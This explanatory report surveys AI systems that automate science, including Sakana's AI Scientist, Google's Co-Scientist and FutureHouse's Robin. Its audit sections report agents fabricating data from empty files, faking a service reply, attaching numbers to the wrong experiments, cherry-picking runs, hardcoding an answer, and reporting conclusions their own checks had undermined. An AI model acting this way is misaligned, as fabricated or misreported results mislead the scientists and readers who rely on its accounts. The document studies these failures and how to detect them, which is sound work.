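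Even the engineer overlooked some errors, including missing stirring commands and settings assigned to the wrong plate. Such errors could mislead an optimising laboratory. An unstirred mixture might give only a somewhat lower reading, which the software would attribute to the recipe. The fault in the Ginkgo plate that contained only glucose and ribose was easy to spot because the plate made no protein.

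PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) reports that AutoLabs successfully translated every experiment and that PNNL doesn't intend it to replace scientists. In the AutoLabs paper, however, all five of the engineer's procedures ran in simulation, but the physical robot carried out only the two simplest. Rock-Torcivia (2026) points out in *Inside AutoLabs* that the evaluation covered one laboratory and one instrument. AutoLabs still needs an expert to give it complete instructions and check its procedures, and it needs automated checks for the small details that experts miss.

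### From a good recipe to an explanation

A laboratory can find a good recipe without anyone learning why it works. In the last round at Ginkgo, for example, recipes with the ingredient spermidine made a median of 0.253 grams of protein per litre, and those without it made 0.131. GPT-5 attributed the difference to spermidine stabilising nucleic acids and the machinery that makes proteins. But GPT-5 had also chosen which recipes contained spermidine, and those recipes may have been better in other ways. To test the explanation, researchers would first need to compare the same recipes with and without spermidine. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's explanations plausible but in need of further experiments.

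Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a company building AI for scientific reasoning, argues in Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence, not by the number of experiments. He has a commercial interest in that view, but the optimising laboratories give little evidence against it. A model can guide a search well even when it doesn't describe the underlying cause. The agent at Livermore fitted its data with the Michaelis–Menten equation, which biochemists use to describe how fast enzymes work. The dye contained no enzymes, but the equation was a reasonable choice because it describes a curve that levels off, as the light readings did.

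## The AI Scientist and audits of papers written by agents

An optimising laboratory produces a recipe and a measurement, and people write the paper. The Tokyo company Sakana AI, working with university researchers in Britain and Canada, has built The AI Scientist, which also writes the paper. It studies machine learning, where experiments can run entirely on a computer, so it needs no robots. It also selects which results to report and interprets them, which gives it more ways to mislead a reader than a robot that reports a yield. Since 2025, several groups have compared papers by this and similar agents with the underlying code and data. They found that the agents usually run experiments but often write papers that don't match what they ran.

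### From an idea to a finished paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the AI Scientist. Sakana AI released the first in 2024 and the second in April 2025. Both run on existing language models.

A person names an area of machine learning, and a language model proposes research ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and drops any idea that seems too similar to published work. In version 1, this search runs for up to ten rounds, and the model also scores its own ideas for interest, novelty and feasibility.

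Version 1 starts its experiments from working code that a person wrote, such as a script that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. A coding assistant edits the code for each of up to five experiments. If a run crashes, the assistant reads the error message and tries again, up to four times.

Version 2 writes its own code and explores many variants in a tree search. Each node is one attempt, with its own plan, script, results and charts. The system marks an attempt as buggy if the script crashes or if a model that can read images finds the charts unclear. It then picks several attempts to build on in parallel. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy one and tries to repair it. Otherwise, a language model picks the most promising working attempt based on its results, training progress and chart quality.

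The search has four stages: getting a simple version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which matter (an ablation study). The best attempt from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. The system also repeats some experiments with different random numbers to measure how much the results vary.

The system writes the paper by filling in a conference template section by section from its notes and charts, and it searches for work to cite. An automated reviewer then evaluates the paper. Version 2 takes from several hours to more than 15 hours to complete the whole process. By default, it used OpenAI's o3 for ideas, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for code and GPT-4o for images. All three models date from 2024 or 2025 and are much weaker than current ones.

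### The automated reviewer

The reviewer runs on o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and follows the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It writes five separate reviews of a paper, then acts as a conference chair and combines them into one decision. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes both its rejections and its acceptances. For a human comparison, they used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees.

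| | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| False-positive rate (rejected papers it would accept) | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| False-negative rate (accepted papers it would reject) | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. For the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer accepted 83% of the accepted papers and rejected 48% of the rejected ones. Human reviewers had the same average with the two shares reversed. The automated reviewer therefore mostly errs by accepting weak papers, while people mostly err by rejecting good ones.

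The 2025 papers are the better test because o4-mini could not have seen those decisions in training. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with human reviewers is inexact, since the two conferences received different papers. Still, a reviewer that accepts half of the papers a conference rejected is a poor filter for a system that can produce many papers cheaply.

Lu and colleagues also used the reviewer to measure progress. The AI Scientist's papers tended to score higher with newer language models and with more experiments in the tree search. The models' release dates account for about half of the variation in scores. However, the reviewer is given only the finished PDF, so better writing could raise a paper's score even if the research were no better.

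### Three papers at a workshop

To test version 2 with human reviewers, Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The conference and the workshop's organisers had agreed to this in advance. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. The workshop focused on the limitations of deep learning and welcomed negative results.

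One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and put it in the top 45% of submissions. The paper proposed a method to help neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways, and reported that the method hadn't worked. The other two papers scored too low for acceptance.

No one edited the papers, but Lu and colleagues picked the most promising outputs at each stage and chose the final three after checking that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. One of these three was accepted, and the acceptance rate for everything the system wrote would probably be lower. The workshop also accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, at most one would be accepted about 22% of the time, so we can't tell from this result whether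 the system's best papers were worse than the typical submission or about as good.

The team had decided to withdraw all three papers whatever the outcome. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the organisers therefore never carried out the final review, in which they could still have rejected the successful paper. The organisers later told Lu and colleagues that they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The team also reviewed the papers itself and judged that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. It found errors that a specialist would notice at once, such as crediting a 2016 textbook author with a type of neural network that two other researchers had introduced in 1997.

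### An independent test of the first version

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested version 1 on a topic they chose themselves, reducing the energy use of recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products). They ran it on GPT-4o from May 2024. A computer science undergraduate set it up and wrote the starting code, and the team supplied two example ideas.

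The AI Scientist added ten ideas to the two examples and labelled all 12 as novel. Several of the ten were well known, including micro-batching, a standard way of training a model on small portions of data. The two examples weren't new either. One was e-fold cross-validation, a way of testing a model that uses less computation, and the system's paper about it didn't cite existing work with exactly that name. Beel and colleagues think the novelty search relied too much on matching keywords.

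Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The system wrote papers about the other seven, and four of these contained wrong or invented numbers. Some also had missing sections, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". In the e-fold experiment, the system planned to compare four settings but ran only one, and didn't rerun the standard method. It then reported that e-fold testing performed better than the standard method, which is impossible by design because its only advantage is that it needs less computation. Another paper claimed an energy saving because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had risen.

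The system's own reviewer rejected all seven papers. It raised some reasonable objections, such as the use of a single small dataset, but did not flag the missing sections or the flawed results. It also rejected nine of ten papers written by people, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted. This early reviewer was evidently far stricter than the one Lu and colleagues tested later, so the reviewer's strictness seems to depend heavily on the model or the instructions.

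Each paper took about $6 in model fees and 3.5 hours of human work. Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate in a hurry. They tested only one topic with one piece of starting code, and newer models write much better code than GPT-4o did in 2024. Studies from 2026 better show which problems have lasted.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong claim

An agent may invent a result, attribute a real result to the wrong experiment, or draw a conclusion that contradicts its own correct numbers. These errors need different remedies, but a reader of the paper can't easily tell them apart.

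Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined where individual numbers came from in *Beyond fabrication*. They used *Into the Unknown*, a public benchmark in which nine agents each tried to write follow-ups to 15 recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. The benchmark includes every agent's code and result files. Its official judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed only 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity. The most common failure was a mismatch between the paper and the code. Papers failed 52% of the criteria that checked for this, but only about 1% of those that checked for obvious cheating, such as writing the desired answer into the code.

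Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of the 211 that were results, the right source supported 158. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six didn't appear at all. After a correction for how the team chose the sample, about 81% of the unsupported numbers came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. In one case, a paper reported the older method's accuracy as the new method's. In others, an agent reported a standard deviation as a mean, or one run's result as the average of three.

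These figures may understate how many numbers were invented. The files contain so many numbers that even a wrong value usually matches one of them. When the team slightly changed genuine numbers, about 88% of the altered values still appeared in the files. Some of the 47 could therefore easily be invented. Invention is unlikely to explain all of them, because mix-ups such as reporting a standard deviation in place of a mean have an obvious cause.

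For the same reason, a program that only looks for a number in the files is almost useless as a check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote one that also compares the words around the number with the labels on the matching result. It then repeats the comparison with ten decoys, copies of the claim with slightly different values, and calculates:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as well as the real number) / 11

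The program certifies a number only if the words match well enough and p is at most 0.1. Since p is 1/11 (about 0.09) when no decoy matches as well and 2/11 (about 0.18) when one does, the real number has to match better than every decoy. One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 under a label for that entropy, and no decoy did as well, so it certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, but the best match was a setting, so the program didn't certify it.

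The program certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them were right. It certifies only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of the rest are also correct, so the lack of certification is not evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised 95% of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven.

A more direct test is to rerun an agent's code. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues did this in *ScientistOne* (2026) for their own system of the same name, version 2 of The AI Scientist and three other systems. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as moving data cheaply between cloud providers. All five used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the differences between them come mainly from the software around the model.

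| System | Papers whose score could be reproduced | Papers whose code broke the task's rules | Made-up references | Papers that described the code correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
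| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The comparison favours ScientistOne, because its makers designed it to meet the standard they used for the audit. Meng and colleagues also had to rewrite many of The AI Scientist's instructions, which assumed that every project involves training a neural network. They say this mismatch distorts The AI Scientist's results on rule-breaking and on descriptions of the code, and that those two results shouldn't count in the comparison. Some of the failures to reproduce a score were technical, such as when several of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because helper files were missing.

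Four of The AI Scientist's seven unreproducible scores came from the wrong stage of its tree search. One paper claimed a score of 25.39, which came from an ablation run, but the program it presented scored 22.79. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking. But one of the four scores was too low, so part of the problem may be confusion about which run was which.

ScientistOne links each number in a draft to a line in the experiment log, and a program checks that the two agree. In its 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers passed, and most of the 12 failures were mistakes by the checking program. This checking is probably a large part of why its scores could be reproduced, but the audit compares whole systems and can't isolate the effect. Alfaqeeh and colleagues similarly recommend that agents insert values directly from result files instead of retyping them. They expect this to remove most misattributed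 numbers but haven't tested it.

### Invented data and references

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested whether agents invent results when they cannot finish a task honestly. Each of its 33 tasks had a hidden obstacle, such as a data file that contained only column headings. The right response was to stop and explain the problem. Seven models attempted each task once. Human annotators found clear misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs (16%) and unsound work in another 43 (19%).

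In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened an empty file of sensor readings and reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It made up vibration and temperature figures and the names of four machines, then drew up a maintenance schedule for them. In another task, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had to use an online service but had no password for it. It wrote a fake reply from the service, including a message number, and analysed that.

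The standard instructions told the agents never to stop, ask for clarification or report failure, so an agent had to disobey them in order to be honest. To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues ran the three missing-data tasks again with and without that part of the instructions:

| | Standard instructions | Without the ban on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task with made-up data | 36 of 63 runs (57%) | 35 of 63 runs (56%) |
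| Did so without disclosing it | 13 of 63 runs (21%) | 2 of 63 runs (3%) |

Removing the ban made the agents much more open about made-up data but no less likely to produce it. Disclosure is also less helpful than it sounds, because agents often mentioned a limitation in one section and left their main findings and recommendations unchanged. According to the abstract, all seven models generated data in the missing-data tasks instead of admitting that the tasks couldn't be done. This is hard to reconcile with the table, whose counts are more reliable and show that agents did not do this in more than 40% of runs.

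Made-up references have a more complete remedy, which is to take references from a database. In the ScientistOne audit, The AI Scientist and ScientistOne did this and had no made-up references. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher relied on the language model's memory, and 21% of DeepScientist's references and 9% of AI-Researcher's didn't exist. AutoResearchClaw also searched databases, but it had three false references. All three came from one wrong title that people had entered in a list of classic papers included with the software, which the system copied into three papers.

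### Conclusions that the agent's own results contradict

The third problem is harder to fix, because the agent often has the evidence it needs and doesn't act on it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 research problems from published papers in seven scientific fields. The agents received the background and the open question but not the paper's findings. Eight combinations of language model and agent software tried every problem, for a total of 800 runs. An AI judge checked all the files from each run for 45 types of fault.

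In 660 of the runs (82.5%), the agent found a critical flaw while reviewing its own work and reported its conclusion anyway. In one run, an agent forecasting the load on heating and cooling systems noticed that its comparison method was broken. It could have fixed the fault by changing one line, but it left the fault in place and opened its abstract with the resulting false claim. The judge also found that agents exaggerated their results and hid negative ones in 78% of runs, and that in 72% they described methods their code didn't implement. One agent's program for a quantum computing problem could search for the answer, but by default it skipped the search and printed an answer the agent had stored in advance.

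On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, about 85% of the faults the judge reported were correct, and it found about 81% of the faults the experts had found. The judge is therefore reasonably accurate. The average run had 16 of the 45 faults, but the study has no comparison with research by people, so nobody knows how many faults the same judge would find there.

People make some of the same mistakes. As Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention, an automated check of psychology papers found at least one inconsistent statistic in about half of them. In another example, the ScientistOne paper says that all five systems matched or beat human experts on every problem, but its results show that three of them did worse than the experts on the cloud problem.

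Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for the cause in how agents reason. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on set tasks in eight areas, without asking for papers. In one task, the agent had to identify the metals in a simulated solution by adding chemicals and watching for changes. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, all older than those in most of the other audits. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label each step in a sample of runs as, for example, a hypothesis, a test or a change of belief.

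In 68% of these runs, agents ignored evidence they had gathered. In only 26%, they changed their minds because a result had refuted a hypothesis. But ignoring evidence doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of runs, on routine tasks such as setting up a simulation, yet the best agents came close to full marks on the simpler versions of these tasks. They ignored it in 60% of runs on tasks that required testing hypotheses, where they did much worse. Many results in a routine task probably need no response, whereas ignoring a result in a chemical analysis can ruin the answer.

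Ríos-García and colleagues tried to help the agents by starting them partway through a successful earlier run. One or two good steps improved results on routine tasks, but on most of the harder ones, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The team also estimated that the model's reasoning ability explained 41.4% of the variation in success that their analysis could account for, while the software around the model explained only 1.5%. They concluded that better software won't solve the problem and that developers need to train models to reason differently.

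That conclusion is too broad. The study compared two simple kinds of agent software, which differ mainly in how the model calls its tools, and neither checks a conclusion against the evidence. In the ScientistOne audit, the language model was the same throughout, but the number of papers that described their code correctly ranged from 3 to 14 out of 15. Agent software can evidently do a lot to stop a paper from misdescribing the work, though it may do less to make an agent consider a hypothesis it has overlooked.

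Fei and colleagues make a similar distinction. They suggest that when an agent writes that its result is unreliable, the software could reject the paper until the agent changes either the result or the claim. They haven't tested this, so no study here has shown a way to reduce the 82.5%.

### Newer models and honest reporting

Stronger models make up results less often. In Fei and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each did so in 3 of 100 runs, compared with 36 for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max. In SciIntegrity-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed clear misconduct in 1 of 33 tasks and Kimi 2.5 Pro in 12. However, Fei and colleagues found unsupported claims at nearly the same rate in all eight combinations, including the strongest.

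*Into the Unknown* included some models that Fei and colleagues didn't test, and a few of these did much better:

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check, out of 15 | Average share of numbers certified by the program |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 76% |
| OpenAI's Sol 5.6 | 6 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 14% |
| Six other agents | 0 | 8–17% |

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which could have biased the results in its favour. But the certifying program, which uses no language model, also ranked the two OpenAI agents first, although it finished only four of Astra's papers and seven of Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. Opus passed 12 of them, compared with the official judge's six, and also found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' papers. OpenAI's agents therefore probably lead whichever judge is used, although the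 exact pass rates depend on the judge.

Claude Opus 5.5 did well with the judge but badly with the program. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect this is because the judge checks only a few headline numbers in each paper, which Opus 5.5 usually gets right. General ability doesn't fully explain the results, since the six agents with no passes include Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The agents also ran in different software, which may account for some of the gap.

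None of the 135 papers met the benchmark's full standard, because even those that passed the integrity check were incomplete or fell short of what a scientist in the field would expect. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe InnovationEval, a 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents barely mentioned this selection or left it out. The numbers they reported were real, but little of the claimed improvement remained once the researchers corrected for the selection.

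*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison with human research. The team includes both researchers behind the data leakage survey. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the study gave agents the same problems as unpublished conference submissions. The agents handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the researchers who wrote the human papers rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and researchers may be hard on a rival attempt at their own problem. But because they had worked on the problem themselves, they could judge better than an automated reviewer whether a paper had added anything.

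## Co-Scientist and Robin, whose hypotheses people test

The AI Scientist runs its own experiments and writes its own papers, and auditors found that such agents often misreport what they did. Co-Scientist, built by Google, and Robin, built by the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, leave the experiments to people. *Nature* published papers on both systems on 19 May 2026. Some of the drugs they proposed had the intended effect on human cells, but neither team tested them in animals or patients. It is also hard to tell how much of each idea was new, because both systems build their hypotheses from published research.

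### From a research goal to a ranked list

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that all ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 models. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language and can add constraints, such as a list of drugs to choose from. A supervisor agent then divides the work among six others.

The Generation agent comes up with hypotheses by searching the web, reading papers and simulating debates between experts. The Reflection agent reviews them. It discards obviously weak ones without looking anything up, then searches the literature on the rest and breaks them into assumptions it can check one by one. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in a tournament. The Evolution agent writes new versions of the leading ones by combining them, simplifying them or filling gaps. The originals stay in the tournament,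 so a bad revision can't replace a good idea without beating it. The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses together, and the Meta-review agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions.

The scientist can add reviews or ideas at any point and receives a ranked list at the end. For the leukaemia study described below, an expert clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal, and choosing candidates for the laboratory took about three hours.

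Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that most of the computing goes into checking hypotheses. Literature search greatly improves judgments of novelty. When Gottweis and colleagues gave the Reflection agent already published ideas, it rated their novelty at 6.1 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.4 with one. However, Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss earlier work behind a paywall, and it has little access to failed experiments.

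### Why a high rating is not evidence of truth

The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. Each new hypothesis starts with 1,200 points. The Ranking agent compares two hypotheses, for the leading ones through a simulated debate, and picks a winner. In the standard Elo formula, the expected score of hypothesis A against hypothesis B is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

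After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one match counts. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose K is 32, a common value in chess. When two new hypotheses are compared, E is 0.5, so the winner rises to 1,216 and the loser falls to 1,184. If the winner is then compared with a hypothesis rated 1,400, its expected score is 0.26, and a win adds another 24 points.

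This calculation uses no experimental results. Each hypothesis gains the points another loses, so a rating only shows how a hypothesis compares with others in its pool, and one will come top even if they are all false. The judge is a Gemini model, like the agents that wrote the hypotheses, so it may make the same errors. Co-Scientist also feeds lessons from earlier debates back to its agents, which could help later hypotheses win debates without making them more likely to be true.

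Gottweis and colleagues found that average ratings across 203 research goals kept rising during a run, which they take as a sign of improving quality. But ratings would also rise if the agents were only learning to produce what the judge rates highly. Questions with known answers give a better test. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the Reflection agent's reviews separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The first Epic sepsis model did about as well in Michigan. The Evolution agent did somewhat better on the same GPQA questions, and its revisions raised precision from 70.9% to 75.4%. Newer models would probably improve on both figures.

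Experts were less impressed than the ratings suggest. Scientists who had set 11 research goals ranked answers to them from Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models, without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist came first overall, with an average rank of 2.36 out of 4. Random ranking would give 2.5, and with only 11 goals that gap could easily be luck. Gottweis and colleagues accept that the study was too small for reliable conclusions.

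### Leukaemia drugs in cell lines

In the first laboratory test, Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against cancer. Gottweis and colleagues gave oncologists its 30 top-ranked suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and the oncologists picked five. Three of these, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, made leukaemia cells less viable. Binimetinib worked at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia cell lines, but took much higher concentrations to affect control cells from a line without leukaemia.

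None of this means the three drugs are good treatments. Cerivastatin is a cholesterol drug that its maker withdrew in 2001 after it caused fatal muscle damage. In an earlier clinical trial, binimetinib did little for patients whose leukaemia had returned after many other treatments. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. But when the team later asked for a detailed clinical analysis, Co-Scientist recommended it for frail patients who had already had many treatments, and who sound much like those in the trial. Gottweis and colleagues present that recommendation as a success and don't discuss the conflict.

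They then set a harder task, asking for drugs that had no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Co-Scientist made its list without expert input, and experts chose three drugs from it. Two of them, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect on MOLM-13 leukaemia cells. The third, KIRA6, inhibited all the cell lines, but by very different amounts:

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 for half its maximum effect | Sensitivity relative to the control cells |
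|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM | 18 times as sensitive |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM | 1.3 times as sensitive |
| TK6 (control) | 180 nM | (baseline) |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM | About a fifth as sensitive |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM | About a tenth as sensitive |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference for KG-1a, which suggests that a dose could kill those cells and spare healthy ones. But in HL-60 and MOLM-13, any dose strong enough to kill the leukaemia cells would do more harm to the control cells. MOLM-13 was also the least sensitive line to KIRA6, so the other two drugs might have done better in a different line.

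The KIRA6 idea also had some precedent. Other researchers had already studied the drug's target, a protein called IRE1α, in this leukaemia, though not with KIRA6. Co-Scientist found that work and rated its own idea as only moderately novel, which seems fair.

The team also tested seven drug combinations for synergy, a combined effect greater than the separate effects would predict. Most were synergistic in MOLM-13 cells, but the results in KG-1a cells were mixed, and some drugs weakened each other's effects.

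Overall, four of the eight single drugs worked in at least some leukaemia cells. The paper has no comparison group, such as drugs picked at random from the same list or chosen by oncologists working alone, so we can't tell whether that rate is high. Cancer drugs often kill cancer cells in a dish, and binimetinib and pacritinib were both developed as cancer drugs. The oncologists had also filtered the list, so they deserve part of the credit.

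### Liver fibrosis and a comparison with an expert

The study of liver fibrosis, scarring that can lead to cirrhosis, did include a comparison. Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford tests drugs against fibrosis on organoids, small clusters of human liver cells that behave somewhat like a liver. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that Peltz tested three drugs based on Co-Scientist's suggestions and two he had picked himself because they featured prominently in the literature on fibrosis. Two of Co-Scientist's three drugs blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate, while neither of Peltz's did. The best result came from vorinostat, a cancer drug, which blocked 91% of a damage response that can cause scarring.

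Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. If two of the five worked and the drugs had been split at random, Co-Scientist's three would include both 30% of the time. Peltz picked his drugs by how often they appeared in the literature, a simple rule that may not be the best an expert can do.

Peltz made some important choices for Co-Scientist too. He said in PsyPost's *Googles AI co scientist just solved a biological mystery that took humans* that he used a single, carefully prepared prompt. It directed the system to epigenomic effects (changes in how cells use their genes) and to his organoid method, so Co-Scientist didn't come up with the general approach. According to Gottweis and colleagues, experts also selected the three top-ranked hypotheses that went forward.

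Google DeepMind points out that only a handful of papers had linked one of the successful drugs to liver fibrosis. Finding those papers is useful, but the link was already in print. When New Scientist covered the early results in March 2025, Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics said there was nothing new in them, because the drugs were well known to act against fibrosis. Peltz's laboratory still produced new evidence about the drugs through its organoid experiments.

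### A mechanism that Imperial College had already found

Co-Scientist produced its best-known result when researchers asked it a question they already knew the answer to. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), pieces of DNA that sit in the chromosomes of bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. To reach another cell, a cf-PICI packs its DNA into a protein shell that it makes itself. It also needs a tail, which it takes from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The tail attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA.

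Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria, so it was puzzling that the same cf-PICIs turned up in very different species. The Imperial team found by experiment that cf-PICIs can use tails from many phages, which gives them access to different bacteria.

The team had not yet published this when Google offered a trial of Co-Scientist. Levey explains in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that a new hypothesis might have taken years to check, so the researchers gave Co-Scientist the problem they had just solved. Two days later, it returned a list of hypotheses with their mechanism ranked first. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) assesses the five highest-ranked hypotheses and reports that some of them had opened new lines of research in the team's laboratories.

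Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) notes that the team had held back the final result because of a pending patent, so Co-Scientist couldn't have found it online. But New Scientist reported that the team had published an important part of the answer in 2023 and that Co-Scientist had been given that paper. The paper showed that cf-PICIs spread by taking tails from phages. At the time, the researchers thought this happened only with phages infecting the same cell. They later learned that cf-PICIs can also pick up tails outside it.

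Penadés replied that everything was already published, but in separate pieces, and that Co-Scientist had put them together. His reply is a reasonable defence of Co-Scientist's usefulness, since the team had the same pieces and needed years to reach the answer, but it also concedes most of the objection. Once someone knows that cf-PICIs take phage tails and asks how they get into so many species, it is fairly natural to guess that they use tails from different phages. New Scientist suggested that Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked the supposed limit that had held the researchers back.

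Accounts of what else Co-Scientist received are hard to compare. Gottweis and colleagues describe the background information as minimal, whereas Levey lists private documents submitted by hand among the system's sources. Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the researchers' several years is also misleading, because the researchers spent much of that time finding out whether the mechanism was real, while Co-Scientist only had to propose it. A stronger test would use dozens of solved but unpublished problems and count how often Co-Scientist ranked the right answer first.

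### Robin and a drug for macular degeneration

Robin also analyses the results of the experiments it proposes. Its agents Crow and Falcon search the literature, and a third agent, Finch, interprets laboratory data, according to Clinical Laboratory International. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the agents run on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

FutureHouse used Robin to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. In this disease, a layer of cells that supports the retina gradually fails. One job of these cells is to engulf and digest worn-out material from the light-sensitive cells next to them, a process called phagocytosis. Drawing on the literature, Robin proposed that increasing phagocytosis with a drug might help, and suggested drugs and a laboratory test.

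People then tested the drugs on retinal cells and uploaded the measurements. Finch analyzed them and picked out Y-27632, a research compound that blocks enzymes called Rho kinases. Robin suggested an experiment to see which genes the compound affected. People ran it, and Finch found increased activity in ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells. In a later round, Robin proposed ripasudil, another Rho kinase blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma. Ripasudil also increased phagocytosis.

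People directed the analysis and checked its results. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* says that scientists upload raw or partly processed data and Finch performs the analysis they request. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts also worked through the same data and confirmed Finch's conclusions. This is a good check on the calculations, and a better one than most of the agents in the previous section had. It wouldn't reveal a fault in the experiment itself, because that would affect both analyses.

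Nature Asia reports that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease. But after Y-27632 had worked, trying another drug that blocks the same enzymes was a small step that many pharmacologists would have taken. Choosing phagocytosis as a target was probably the larger contribution. An experiment on isolated cells can't show whether increasing phagocytosis would slow the loss of sight.

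### Kosmos and the accuracy of its statements

Some of the same researchers later built Kosmos at Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse. A person supplies a dataset and a broad goal, and Kosmos works for up to 12 hours, alternating between data analysis and literature search. Its agents keep a shared record of findings, so each can build on the others' work. In an average run, Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code, then writes a report that links each statement to a paper or to the code behind it.

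These links allow other people to check the report one statement at a time. For *Kosmos* (2025), independent scientists assessed 102 statements from three reports:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines findings | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

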